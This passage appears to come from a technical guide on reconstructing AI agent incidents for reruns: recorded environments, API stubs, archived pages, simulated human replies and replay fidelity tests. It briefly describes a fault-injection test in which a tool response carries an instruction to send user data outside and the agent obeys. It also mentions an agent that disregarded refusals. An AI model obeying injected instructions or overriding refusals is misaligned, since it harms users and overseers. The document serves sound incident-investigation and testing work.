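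*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such files to test agents that operate a browser. The researchers recorded 29 real websites, including GitHub and Zendesk, and 62 synthetic ones. During a test, a local server answers the browser's requests from the recording while the page's own scripts run as usual. The agent gets a short task, such as choosing a start date in a calendar, and a program checks the final state of the page. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy and can't change the real site. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the 2025 models tested, completed 64.8% of the 200 test tasks, which all used recordings of real sites. Three people completed 87% of another 60 tasks on recordings of real sites, so the recordings evidently supported a good deal of interaction.

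Srivastava and colleagues picked sites that they could record, whereas an investigator has to work with the sites the agent visited. They note that sites that block robots or use Cloudflare, a protection service, often can't be archived. Their server displays an error when a file is missing, and it can't replay interactions that nobody recorded. The shop's agent could therefore unfold a section of the recorded help page if its text was already in the file, but it couldn't search the help centre for "outage", because the provider's server has to compute those results. They also didn't compare agents on a recording with the same agents on the live site, so their scores can't show whether an agent behaves the same way on both.

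*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 12,326 failed runs for testing whether models can find the step that caused a failure. Its software replays a recorded successful run exactly up to one step and injects an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the software keeps the run only if the error turns success into failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that *Who&When Pro* says it replays the recording because generating the whole run again would let the earlier steps drift, but it gives no rate for this drift.

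Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, mention that Who&When Pro describes cached tool observations and checks on browser replay. A browser needs its own check because returning a page's recorded text does not open the page. If the shop's rerun goes live at step 21, the browser must be on the help page with the same menus open for the agent's next click to work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp treat "exact" as the benchmark's own description of its replay, and criticise such methods for not reporting a replay certificate. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the faulty step. An investigator who edits a recorded response should therefore make sure that its style or format doesn't reveal the edit.

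Recordings also make it easy to change one response and keep the others. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) does this for agents that reach their tools through MCP, a standard for connecting models to software. The faults it introduces include timeouts and values that are a week out of date. In one example, the agent has to summarise the user's latest invoice. The second run keeps the task, tools and cached responses of the first, except that one tool's response now contains an instruction to send user data to an outside address, and the agent obeys. A third run repeats the fault with a safeguard that removes the instruction, to confirm that the safeguard works.

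### Matching a new request to a recorded one

A stub must check whether a new request matches a recorded one. A character-by-character comparison is too strict, because two programs can list the same fields in a different order. Khatchadourian recommends deliberately removing such differences and keeping everything meaningful, such as an account number. The stub should also distinguish a missing response from an empty one. If it returns an empty list because it has no recording, the agent may conclude that a customer has no payments.

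Srivastava and colleagues had to handle web addresses containing timestamps, random numbers or session identifiers, which change on every run. A stub can ignore a timestamp that only stops the browser from using an old copy of a page, but not one that selects which month's payments to return.

Login tokens, the temporary codes that a service issues after a login, are particularly awkward to replay. Liu and Lu reran the agent's recorded code, unchanged, for 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for things like email, music and payments. The replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results in 42 runs. In 25 of the other 29, the first mismatch was in text about when a token expires. Liu and Lu let these 25 continue, and 24 ended with the same database changes and test results as the original, while the last ran out of time. A strict comparison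 of the output would have rejected those 24 replays. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 of the 71 runs matched.

Ignoring tokens altogether can cause a different error. In a run with 20 logins, one restoration issued a new token each time and another reused one token, yet both passed all the checks. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. The restoration with different tokens accepted the request and stored a new playlist record, while the one with a single token refused because the logout had cancelled that token. For the billing API, the stub should therefore pair each recorded token with one new token and keep track of logouts. Liu and Lu also point out that an agent could react to changed text, so hiding token differences from the comparison doesn't make them harmless in a rerun.

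The same request may have several recorded responses. Suppose the outage ended at 13:30, and the original agent queried customer C-1041 at 09:14, receiving "inactive", and again at 13:50, receiving "active". In a rerun, the agent makes the query only once, at 13:50. A stub that returns recordings in their original order would return "inactive", although the real API had recovered by then. A stub that selects recordings by simulated time would correctly return "active". For a service that returns the next page of a list with each call, the order of calls matters more than the time.

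Requests can also overlap without being identical. At step 12 the agent asked about C-1041 and C-1042 together, but in a rerun it may ask about C-1041 alone. A stub that stores one status per customer can handle this if the API treats single and combined requests alike. If the agent can change anything at the provider, for example by cancelling a subscription, the stub must also store the change and include it in later responses.

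### The provider's logs

The shop should request the provider's records early and quote exact times and request identifiers, because the records may cover customers that the agent never asked about. The provider may have stored only the time and status code of each call, which would confirm that the agent made the call but not what data it received. The provider's logs can also differ from what the agent received. The first attempt at step 12 timed out after five seconds, but the provider may have logged it as a success if its server finished the response a second later.

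The provider's explanation of the fault can be more useful than the logs. Suppose the provider writes that its API lost contact with the payment records from 08:50 to 13:30 and returned "inactive" for every customer it couldn't look up. The shop then knows how the API would have answered about any customer during those hours.

### Pages from web archives

If the shop didn't record the help page, an archive may have a copy. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that its Wayback Machine held about 72% of a sample of web addresses. Another 18% were live but not archived, so they would be lost if their owners removed them. The archive reduced the share of unreachable addresses from one in four to one in ten. These figures are based on the status codes servers returned, not the pages' contents, so a copy of a login form could count as a success. Public archives rarely hold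 the pages customers see after logging in.

An archive labels a page with the time it saved the main file, but it may have saved the images, scripts and data at other times. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) found that at most 38.7% of archived pages were temporally coherent, meaning their parts had existed together. At most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Filling gaps from several archives raised average completeness by 3.1% to 4.1% but reduced coherence.

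*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014), by the same three researchers, describes a weather page that has 128 embedded files and was saved on 9 December 2004. The archive had saved one advertisement almost two months before the page and a logo 18 days before it, and had no copy of one small image. The framework classifies each embedded file by whether it existed in its archived form when the main page was saved, with further categories for doubtful cases.

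The rates overstate the problem for an agent that reads only text, because an old advertisement hardly matters to it. The risk is greater when the page's text comes from a separate file. Suppose the archive saved the frame of the provider's help page in June and its text in August. After the July outage, the provider added, "During service interruptions, paying customers may appear as inactive." The archived page is dated June, but the agent in the rerun reads a warning that didn't exist on the day of the incident. It might then keep the accounts, and the shop would wrongly conclude that the original agent had ignored the help page.

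Investigators can check whether a file had the same content on the day of an incident by comparing copies saved before and after it. For a July incident, if the June and August copies are identical, the file probably had the same content in July, unless someone changed it and changed it back. The August copy may also have a last-modified date. If that date is before the incident and the provider's server set it correctly, the file existed in this form on the day. Linked pages need to be checked too, because a link in an archive can lead to a page from a different date.

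In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and Van de Sompel (2023) warn against using checksums to confirm that an archived page has not changed. The shop should download the chosen copy once, store it with its checksum, and use that file in every rerun.

### Test environments and simulated services

Many API providers offer a test environment where developers can try requests on invented customers. It usually returns correct formats and realistic error messages, which helps when the agent in a rerun sends a malformed request. But it runs the provider's current software and has no outage. The shop could place a small program in front of the test environment to replace the invented statuses with recorded ones.

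The shop can also write its own simulated service. With the provider's explanation of the fault, the rules are short:

```
billing_status(customer, time):
    if a recorded answer applies at this time:  return it           (recorded)
    if time is from 08:50 until before 13:30:   return "inactive"   (inferred)
    otherwise:                                  stop the rerun      (unknown)
```

A simulation written in ordinary code, such as the retailer's back office in *ReplayRCA*, is repeatable. The paper's evaluation also blocks a task from running if the code that generates the starting state has changed, which prevents an investigator from comparing reruns that began from different states.

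A language model can play the service instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey this approach and call such a simulation a text world model:

ŝ_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the current state, a_t is the agent's action, and ŝ_{t+1} is the model's prediction of the next state, such as a web page or an API response. The cited accuracy is about 99% for single steps in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. But if each of 40 responses had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all of them were right would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

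Web pages are harder because they are long, and an action usually changes only a small part of them. Many simulations therefore predict only the change. Li and colleagues describe one comparison in which short descriptions of the change were about as useful as full page code for choosing the next action, but got worse faster over longer sequences.

None of these results shows that a model could stand in for the billing API during its outage. A model can learn the stable rules of a household game from examples, but it can't work out from general knowledge whether customer C-2000 paid in June, because that fact is in the provider's records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that plausible predictions depend on background facts and that a text world rarely has a single right next state. Developers can tolerate this when they need training data. In a system called Simia, a model simulated the user,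 the agent and the environment, and produced over 90,000 steps of training data without access to the real environment. An investigator, however, has to know what this API would have returned that morning.

### When the rerun asks something nobody recorded

Reruns often diverge from the recording early, so the shop has to decide in advance how its stub will handle a request that isn't in the recording. Suppose the agent in a rerun asks about C-2000, a paying customer whom the original agent never looked up, and the provider hasn't explained the fault.

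| Rule | What the agent receives | What it may conclude | Likely effect on the deletion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the rerun | Nothing | Nothing | This rerun has no outcome |
| Return an error | "Service unavailable" | The provider has a problem | Too low |
| Return an error | "Customer not found" | The account is abandoned | Too high |
| Call the live API, read-only | "Active" | Some customers do still pay, so the API seems to work | Uncertain, because recorded and live answers mix |
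| Have a model invent the answer | "Active" or "inactive" | Whatever the invented answer suggests | Unpredictable |

Stopping adds no false information, but leaving out the stopped reruns can bias the result. Suppose the shop does 100 reruns. The stub stops 40 of them because the agent asks for more information, and 45 of the other 60 end in deletion. The deletion rate among completed reruns is 75%. But the agent was probably more careful in the reruns that stopped, since it was checking further before it acted. If d is the number of deletions, u the number of stopped reruns and n the total, the rate p without any stops lies in the range

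d/n ≤ p ≤ (d + u)/n

or between 45% and 85% here, before allowing for chance. The shop should report the whole range.

An error message is appropriate if the original service would have returned the same one. During this outage, the API returned normal-looking responses with incorrect data, so "service unavailable" would give the agent a hint of the problem that it didn't have in the original run. A message such as "no recording found" would be worse, because the agent might realize it was calling a stub.

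With a live call, the agent would see "inactive" for 4,000 customers from the recording and "active" for C-2000 from the repaired API. It could take the mixture as proof that the API can tell paying customers from lapsed ones and delete with more confidence, or it could become suspicious and ask about other customers. Neither reaction was part of the incident. Live calls suit information that hardly changes, such as a list of country codes. Even then, the shop should use a read-only login, since some services change data in response to what looks like a simple lookup. It should also save the response for later reruns.

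If the shop lets a model invent answers, it should give the model the recorded responses from the outage, because a model with only the API's documentation will probably answer as if the service were working. The stub should store each invented answer and reuse it, so that C-2000 doesn't switch between "active" and "inactive" within one rerun. The shop can mark each invented answer in the "served_from" field of the boundary record, and later count how many deletions followed one.

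The shop can often test each plausible answer instead of inventing one. If it doesn't know whether the provider's status page reported the outage that morning, it can do one set of reruns with a page that reports normal operation and another with a page that reports the outage. Deletion rates of 44% and 42% would mean that the missing page hardly matters. If the rates were 44% and 6%, the shop couldn't explain the deletion until it knew whether the original agent could have found the outage report.

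## Supplying the human replies

The shop has only one recorded reply from the manager, "fine, go ahead". Suppose it answered the message, "The cleanup is ready. Shall I proceed?" In a rerun, the agent might instead warn that 4,000 inactive accounts is twice the usual number. A stub can return "fine, go ahead" to either message, and the conversation will read naturally, but the manager might not have approved the cleanup after reading the warning.

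### When a recorded reply still applies

A stub for the billing API can detect a new request by comparing customer numbers. But an approval fits almost any question, so investigators have to compare the facts in the agent's original message with those in the rerun, such as the number of accounts, whether the deletion is reversible and any doubts the agent mentions. The recorded reply still applies if only the wording has changed, but if the new message adds a fact, reusing the reply means guessing how the person would have answered.

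Replies go out of date quickly because people respond to what an agent has just done. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users push back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 such sessions with new agents. One of its simulated users could choose when to send each recorded message but could not change the content or order. In 96.1% of its replays, this simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. It had no recorded message that fitted, so it mostly accepted what the agent did or told it to carry on. A language model counted these cases, so the exact figure is uncertain. A stub for the shop's manager could fail in the same way.

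Some people approve requests without reading them, and their replies are easier to reuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A stub that approves everything would be exactly right if the shop's manager had switched on automatic approval, and nearly right if the manager usually approved requests within seconds of opening them. The hours that passed before "fine, go ahead" don't prove that the manager read the request carefully, because the manager may have opened it just before replying.

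A fixed reply also narrows what the rerun measures. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations with the user's messages held constant, and states that the effects it measures depend on those messages and exclude any later change in the user's behaviour. If every rerun returns "fine, go ahead", the shop measures only the controlled direct effect of the API's false data, which leaves out any refusal that correct data might have prompted.

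### Four ways to supply a reply

| Option | Cost | Likely error | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the reply verbatim | Almost nothing | Approves something the person never considered | The new question contains the same facts, or the person approved everything |
| Apply a written rule | Some hours of reading old messages | Treats an unusual request as routine | The person answered many similar requests before the incident |
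| Ask the same person again | Their time for every new question | Too cautious, because they know the outcome | A few questions decide the result |
| Have a model play the person | Little per reply, plus the time of people who check it | Too cooperative, too uniform or too attentive | Minor clarifications, or a first search for the replies that matter |

Suppose the manager answered 60 cleanup requests in the year before the incident. They approved every request for fewer than 500 accounts and asked for a list whenever the number was higher. Investigators could turn this pattern into a rule for the stub. They should write the rule from some of the 60 replies, then test it on the others and on the reply from the incident. If the rule predicts a request for a list but the manager answered "fine, go ahead", the rule may be wrong, or the manager may have acted out of character that day, in which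 case the approval itself needs explaining.

Kim and colleagues' software uses a language model to write such rules. From a recorded session, it extracts what the user wanted, their criteria for accepting work, and the conditions under which they raised or dropped a request. After each new agent action, it checks these conditions and writes a reply. The simulated user therefore objects to an early code change only if the agent makes one.

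One test compared two agents, one told to avoid everything the real user had objected to and the other told to repeat it. With the simulated user, the better-behaved agent scored higher in 66.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. With the scripted user, it scored higher in 55.6%, which could be chance. A model judge rated the simulated user's replies only slightly more similar to the real ones than the scripted user's, at 53.2 points out of 100 against 51.3.

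A rule does not cover situations that the person never faced. If the manager had never received a warning about an outage, their 60 replies contain no evidence of how they would have reacted to one. A rule based on replies from quiet mornings also may not fit a busy afternoon. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that people's permission decisions depend on the scope and risk of an action, and that how closely they monitor an agent varies with trust, time and fatigue.

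### Asking someone who knows the outcome

The shop could show the manager the clearer warning and ask what they would have answered. But the manager now knows that the deletion affected paying customers, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The manager may also be trying to protect their job. They will probably say they would have refused, whether or not this is true, and the shop will conclude that a clearer warning would have prevented the harm.

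The answer is still useful because the error probably runs in this direction. If the manager says they would have approved even the clearer message, the shop can take this fairly seriously, since admitting it is against their interest. If the manager says they would have refused, that shows only how strict they might have been.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by asking the manager for a reply before the manager learns what happened, though this is rarely possible. They can also change the names and numbers in the request and hide it among a dozen others. Or they can ask colleagues in the same role who haven't heard about the incident, but those colleagues may be stricter or more lenient than the manager.

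*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a design for such a test. Eighty volunteers, divided among four interfaces, each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent. The interfaces ranged from a bare request to one that linked the action to the agent's earlier steps and their combined consequences. The shop could similarly give half of the manager's colleagues the original question and half the clearer one, then compare the approval rates.

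The manager may find it easier to judge replies than to invent them. Kim and colleagues had 16 users of coding agents rate replies that the software had written in their name. They marked 49% as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". However, the participants had no accident to explain, and recognising their own style is different from knowing what they would have approved.

### Delay, silence and interruptions

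The shop's agent sent its question in the morning and deleted the accounts at 14:02. The outage ended at 13:30, so an agent that checked again after the manager's reply would have received correct data. If a stub replies immediately, the agent acts during the outage, and a second check still returns "inactive". The agent loses a chance to discover the mistake, which could raise the deletion rate.

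Instead of waiting five hours for each rerun, investigators can move the copy's clocks forward by the recorded delay, provided that they also apply the changes customers made during that time. They should also test a short delay, because a more alarming question might have received a faster answer.

The manager might also never have replied. Some scaffolding then waits indefinitely, some tells the agent that nobody answered, and some lets it continue after a time limit. The stub has to reproduce whichever happened in the original run. Models are poor at staying silent when they play a person. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that assistant models playing users rarely ended a conversation where the real user had.

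Investigators should tie an interruption to its cause instead of to a step number or a time. In *PersonaForge* (2026), 36.0% of users' corrections came after the agent had run a tool. Suppose the manager wrote "stop" at 14:05 because a customer had phoned about a missing account. The stub should send this message only in reruns where the agent deletes accounts, about three minutes after the deletion. The message's effect also depends on when the agent's program delivers it. If the program holds messages until the current tool call finishes, "stop" cannot halt a single command that deletes all 4,000 accounts, but it could halt an agent that deletes them one by one.

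### How simulated people differ from real ones

The text world models that Li and colleagues survey can also predict a user's reply. Experiments with real people give reasons for caution.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with models. The simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. In a small trial with GPT-5-mini, instructions to behave more like the people in the study lowered its overall score for similarity to them from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

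Errors in simulated replies don't always favour the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

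More worryingly for incident investigators, simulating the customer shifted blame towards the agent. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and attributed 48.9% of the failures to the agent in the first group and 24.5% in the second. The human customers misunderstood their instructions or followed them only partly, and caused most of the failures in their group. An investigator who replaces a confused person with a precise model could therefore blame the agent for a failure that began with the person.

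Training a model on real users' messages helps it simulate them. Naous and colleagues trained one on 343,951 conversations. When GPT-4o, as the assistant, suggested a different topic, their model kept to its original request in 94.65% of cases, compared with 70.95% for GPT-4o playing the user. In simulated mathematics and programming tasks, the assistant scored 57.4% with the trained user and 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user. More recent work has narrowed the gap with real users without closing it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user kept to its task, ended properly and passed as human on at least one of three automatic detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of their trained model's conversations were valid, compared with 6.7% of GPT-5.6-Sol's and 80.2% of real ones. They estimate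 that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with their model and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol. They trained and tested their model only on chatbot conversations, in which users had no files or tools to supervise.

Simulating a particular manager is harder than simulating a typical one. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models given detailed data about individual people. These models predicted the people's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random guesses. A model given all of a manager's emails may still answer much as a typical manager would.

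Most of these studies simulated customers or chatbot users making their own requests, while the shop's manager had to judge a request from an agent. A cooperative model playing the manager might approve too readily, or it might be too perceptive. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the real user complained that a display wasn't updating, while the simulated user identified the programming mistake and proposed a fix. A simulated manager could likewise recognise the API fault and warn the agent, and the shop can't assume that this error would offset the tendency to approve too readily.

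Investigators should at least limit the model playing the manager to what the manager had on screen. The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) can run commands in the agent's workspace and read its files, which suits a programmer but not a manager with a chat window. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user reads every tool result, while a real person may only skim, so such a model could not reproduce an approval that someone gave without looking. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of the tests to see whether the conclusions hold.

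### Messages from other agents

Suppose the approval had come from a second AI agent that checks deletions against company policy. Unlike the manager, this agent can answer a new question without hindsight if investigators restore the history it had before the incident. They can also ask it the same question 50 times and measure how often it approves.

To do this, they have to restore the second agent's situation as fully as the first one's, including its copy of the retention policy if it consulted one. If the two agents shared a notes file, both have to see the same version.

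Whether to rerun the sender depends on what investigators want to learn. They can keep the recorded message fixed if they are asking why the first agent deleted the accounts after receiving approval. To find out whether the pair would do it again, they have to let both agents respond to each other, which takes more reruns because both agents' behavior can vary. If the sender belongs to another company, investigators may be unable to rerun it unless that company agrees to do so, and they would then need to treat its messages like a person's.

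### Running the most and least permissive replies

When nobody knows how the manager would have answered, the shop should do reruns with both the most permissive and the least permissive plausible replies. The first might be "Yes, delete them all, no need to ask again", and the second "No, don't delete anything until I've seen the list". Both should resemble something the manager has written or could have written in their role. If the agent asks more than once, the stub should keep the same position.

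If a is the unknown probability that the manager would have given the permissive reply instead of the strict one, the deletion rate is

p = a · p_permissive + (1 − a) · p_strict

so it must lie between the two measured rates. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Reply | Deletion rate with false API data | Deletion rate with correct data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
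| Strict | 2% | 0% | 2 points |

The shop should report both rows. The false data raised the deletion rate by 18 points with the permissive reply and by only 2 points with the strict one. These differences assume that the manager would have answered the same way in both conditions. If correct data would also have changed the agent's question and the manager's answer, the total effect could be anywhere from −10 points (2 − 12) to 30 points (30 − 0). The shop would then need to learn more about the manager to say how much harm the outage caused.

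An intermediate reply, such as "Check ten of them against the payments table first," might prevent more deletions than a flat refusal, especially with an agent that disregards refusals, as Replit's did. If the manager often asked for checks, the shop should add a run with such a reply.

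## Testing the reconstruction against the original run

The shop now has a restored accounts table, a stub for the billing API and two plausible replies from the manager. Before it does hundreds of reruns with them, it should check that the restored situation behaves like the one its agent faced. The original situation no longer exists, so investigators have to compare the reconstruction with what the original run left behind, mainly its log.

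### Four tests, from weak to strong

The basic check is to replay the agent's recorded actions in the copy and compare the results with those of the original run. Investigators can require agreement at several levels.

| Test | What has to match | An error in the shop's copy that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same final verdict | The overall result, here the deletion of 4,000 accounts | The retention policy has the wrong wording |
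| Same database contents | Every row of every table | The agent's session starts in the wrong folder |
| Same output for every recorded command | Each result that the original agent received | A customer whom the agent never looked up is missing |
| Same behaviour under further actions | Responses to actions that the original agent never took | Any error that the chosen actions don't expose |

A matching verdict is weak evidence that a reconstruction is faithful, because very different runs can end the same way. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they call tools. The leaderboard's tests of longer conversations mainly compare the final state with the correct one, so a model that deletes a file and creates it again scores as well as one that leaves the file alone.

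Under a strict definition, a coding agent's run is reproducible if replaying its edits from the original version of the code produces exactly the files it committed, and each shell command prints exactly the same bytes when rerun in the same folder. If a command's output differs, the run depended on something missing from the trajectory, such as a package version or a network response.

Many checks of commands are looser than this. Gonuguntla compared only return codes and found almost no mismatches. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* used the same collection of programming problems but also compared printed output and file changes, and rejected about a quarter of its runs. The first mismatch was in a return code in only one of the 24 rejected runs, so the stricter comparison probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results.

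A byte-for-byte comparison also rejects harmless differences, such as a new timestamp. The study of prefix values therefore used 26 rules to mask values like durations, temporary file paths and memory addresses. It set the rules before the first agent run, so nobody could add one to excuse a mismatch after seeing it. It also accepted outputs with the same lines, or even the same characters, in a different order. Ignoring character order would be dangerous in the shop, because the payment dates "12 June" and "21 June" would count as a match. In *Trace2Eval*, an AI agent judges how well each pair of results agrees, so investigators who use its scores should read every imperfect match themselves.

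Even perfect agreement on the recorded commands leaves part of the state untested. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the leaderboard's checker ignores the current folder of its simulated file system, so an agent can be in the wrong folder without failing until a later command depends on the current folder. Liu and Lu demonstrated this with two copies of such a file system, one complete and one rebuilt only from the data that the checker compares. Both passed the check, but the same command then created a file in the original subfolder of the complete copy and in the top folder of the rebuilt one.

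Suppose the shop's agent moved into a folder of old exports and then ran a command that deletes everything in the current folder. In a copy with this error, the command would delete the whole workspace, and investigators would record a harm that the original agent could not have caused. Since a rerun consists largely of actions that nobody recorded, the fourth test matters most, and it can never be complete.

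A replay can pass one test and fail another that looks weaker, so investigators should run all four. Liu and Lu found replays that printed exactly the recorded output even though their databases differed from the original, and others whose databases matched but whose printed text differed.

### Copies that agree with one another

Restoring the state several times and comparing the copies is a convenient test, but it finds only errors that differ between copies. If the shop restores five databases from a backup that lacks the last two minutes of payments, comparing them will not reveal that the payments are missing.

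Random numbers can cause the same problem, though less obviously. Programs usually generate them with a formula that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. The next number depends on the seed and on how many numbers the program has already drawn.

Suppose a simulated tool draws a number from a seeded random sequence on each call and fails if the number is below 0.20. The sequence begins 0.62, 0.11, 0.87, and its 31st to 33rd numbers are 0.53, 0.91 and 0.08. The original run had drawn 30 numbers before the snapshot, so its next two calls succeed and the third fails. A copy restored into a new process with the same seed starts the sequence from the beginning, so its second call fails and its third succeeds. Five such copies all fail at the second call, so they match one another but not the original run.

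Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how often this happens in their comparison of snapshots with re-executed prefixes. The comparison used 24 states, covering six subject areas, two task sizes and two points in each run. A fixed script replaced the model. It had the correct answers and retried failed tool calls, making at most ten attempts per item.

They first turned off the random tool failures and restored five copies of each state they tested. The copies' hashes (checksums of their full contents) matched in all 144 checks. They also planted 45 single errors, such as a changed counter or a missing message, and the hash check caught all of them. They then turned the failures on and compared each restored copy with the live run.

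| Restoration, or comparison | States that differed at a 5% failure rate | States that differed at a 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by re-executing the prefix, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Identical snapshot, process restarted with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Identical snapshot with the random-number position restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
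| Five seeded copies of a snapshot, compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grade, in any of these conditions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots had identical hashes because none of their fields contained the position in the random sequence. When restored with the right seed but the wrong position, they diverged about as often as two unrelated sequences of failures would. Pakhomov and Nijkamp put that rate at 45% and 84%. Without the position, the seed was therefore almost useless for predicting which calls would fail.

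An earlier version of the experiment used no seed when restoring the copies. The five copies of a state then disagreed with one another in 17 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 22 at the higher one, so comparing them would have exposed the problem. Giving every copy the same seed, which looks like good practice, removed the disagreement but left the error in place, and only a comparison with a separately executed run revealed it.

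Restoring the position made the replay exact for Pakhomov and Nijkamp's script, but they caution that the snapshot may still be incomplete. A different script might have exposed another omission.

The script retried until a call succeeded, so the failures changed its path but never the final grade. A test based on the grade would have wrongly indicated perfect restoration. A language model might respond to an error by giving up, guessing or trying another tool. No model acted in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the hidden difference would change an agent's behaviour. That possibility matters for the shop, where a single timeout might lead the agent to check the provider's status page.

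### A restore that did nothing and a model that would not repeat itself

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested AppWorld, the simulated set of apps that Liu and Lu used. They saved its database files partway through a scripted run and later copied them back. The program still had the databases open in memory and went on using those, so the restored files had no effect, and it reported no error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp noticed only because they compared the contents after the restoration with the saved contents. When they cleared the open databases before restoring the files, all 25 restored copies, five for each of five tasks, gave matching results.

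The shop could easily make this mistake with the billing client's cache. Replacing the file of cached answers does nothing if the running client has already loaded the old ones. Inspecting the files would not reveal the error, so investigators should read the state back through the same program that the agent will use.

In a small test of a hosted model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests byte for byte, with the same seed and a temperature of 1. None of the four resulting pairs of responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave identical output. Four pairs from one provider can't establish a general rate, and the provider may have silently ignored the seed. But the test shows that an investigator can't assume a hosted model will repeat its output exactly just because its interface accepts a seed.

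### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should publish a replay certificate. Investigators use a fixed set of test actions to measure agreement, and decide beforehand what rate they will accept. The kind of claim determines what the certificate has to show.

If the claim concerns one exact path, the restored run and the reference run use the same random numbers, and their results must match step by step. If the claim concerns how often something happens, investigators run both the original and the restored situation repeatedly, and the rates of a named outcome, such as deletion, must differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance. In both cases, investigators first leave the agent's history unedited, so that any difference comes from the restoration. They also plant known errors to see whether their test detects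 them, and they count the restorations that crashed or never reached the intended state.

The rule proposed for a larger experiment is to use a state only if five restored copies agree with one another and a continuation from the restored state matches a separately executed run. The second requirement would have caught the random-number error.

The proposal is still untested as a standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp state that neither measurement in their paper applies it, and nobody has run the larger experiment. For claims about rates, they calculate that detecting a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points would take 400 to 550 effectively independent pairs of runs, and showing that two rates agree within 5 points would take about 1,500.

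An incident happens only once, so investigators cannot measure its original deletion rate and compare it with the reconstruction's. The study of prefix values could make such a comparison because its programming tasks can be started afresh at any time. For each of five tasks, it compared eight attempts from the restored starting point with eight ordinary attempts. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, one task had no successes against two, another had four against six, and groups of eight are too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

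The shop can avoid part of the difficulty by rehearsing the restoration. It starts the agent on a similar task in an isolated copy of its systems, takes a snapshot partway through, and lets that copy keep running for comparison. The rehearsal tests the shop's method of restoration, but the shop still has to check the restored incident against the log.

### Which mismatches matter

A failed test may reveal a serious error or a harmless change in wording. Liu and Lu's replays of 71 failed AppWorld runs help distinguish the two. They replayed each run twice under its declared settings, with one random seed at the start, and twice with the random-number generator reset before every step. A run counted as a match only if both attempts matched.

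| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 | 26 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 4 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 0 |

The one run missing from the best results ran out of time under both conditions, so its final state is unknown.

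Token expiry times account for 22 of the 26 runs in the first row's gap, and the databases still matched in those runs. The other two runs that failed with the generator reset differed only in the wording of Python's error messages.

In the remaining four runs of the gap, the printed output and the test results matched but the databases did not. Liu and Lu ruled out the possibility that the program had merely written the same changes in a different order. The phone app's tables contained different data, including different password reset codes. The test results did not show this difference because they record whether the agent completed its task, and all 71 agents had failed.

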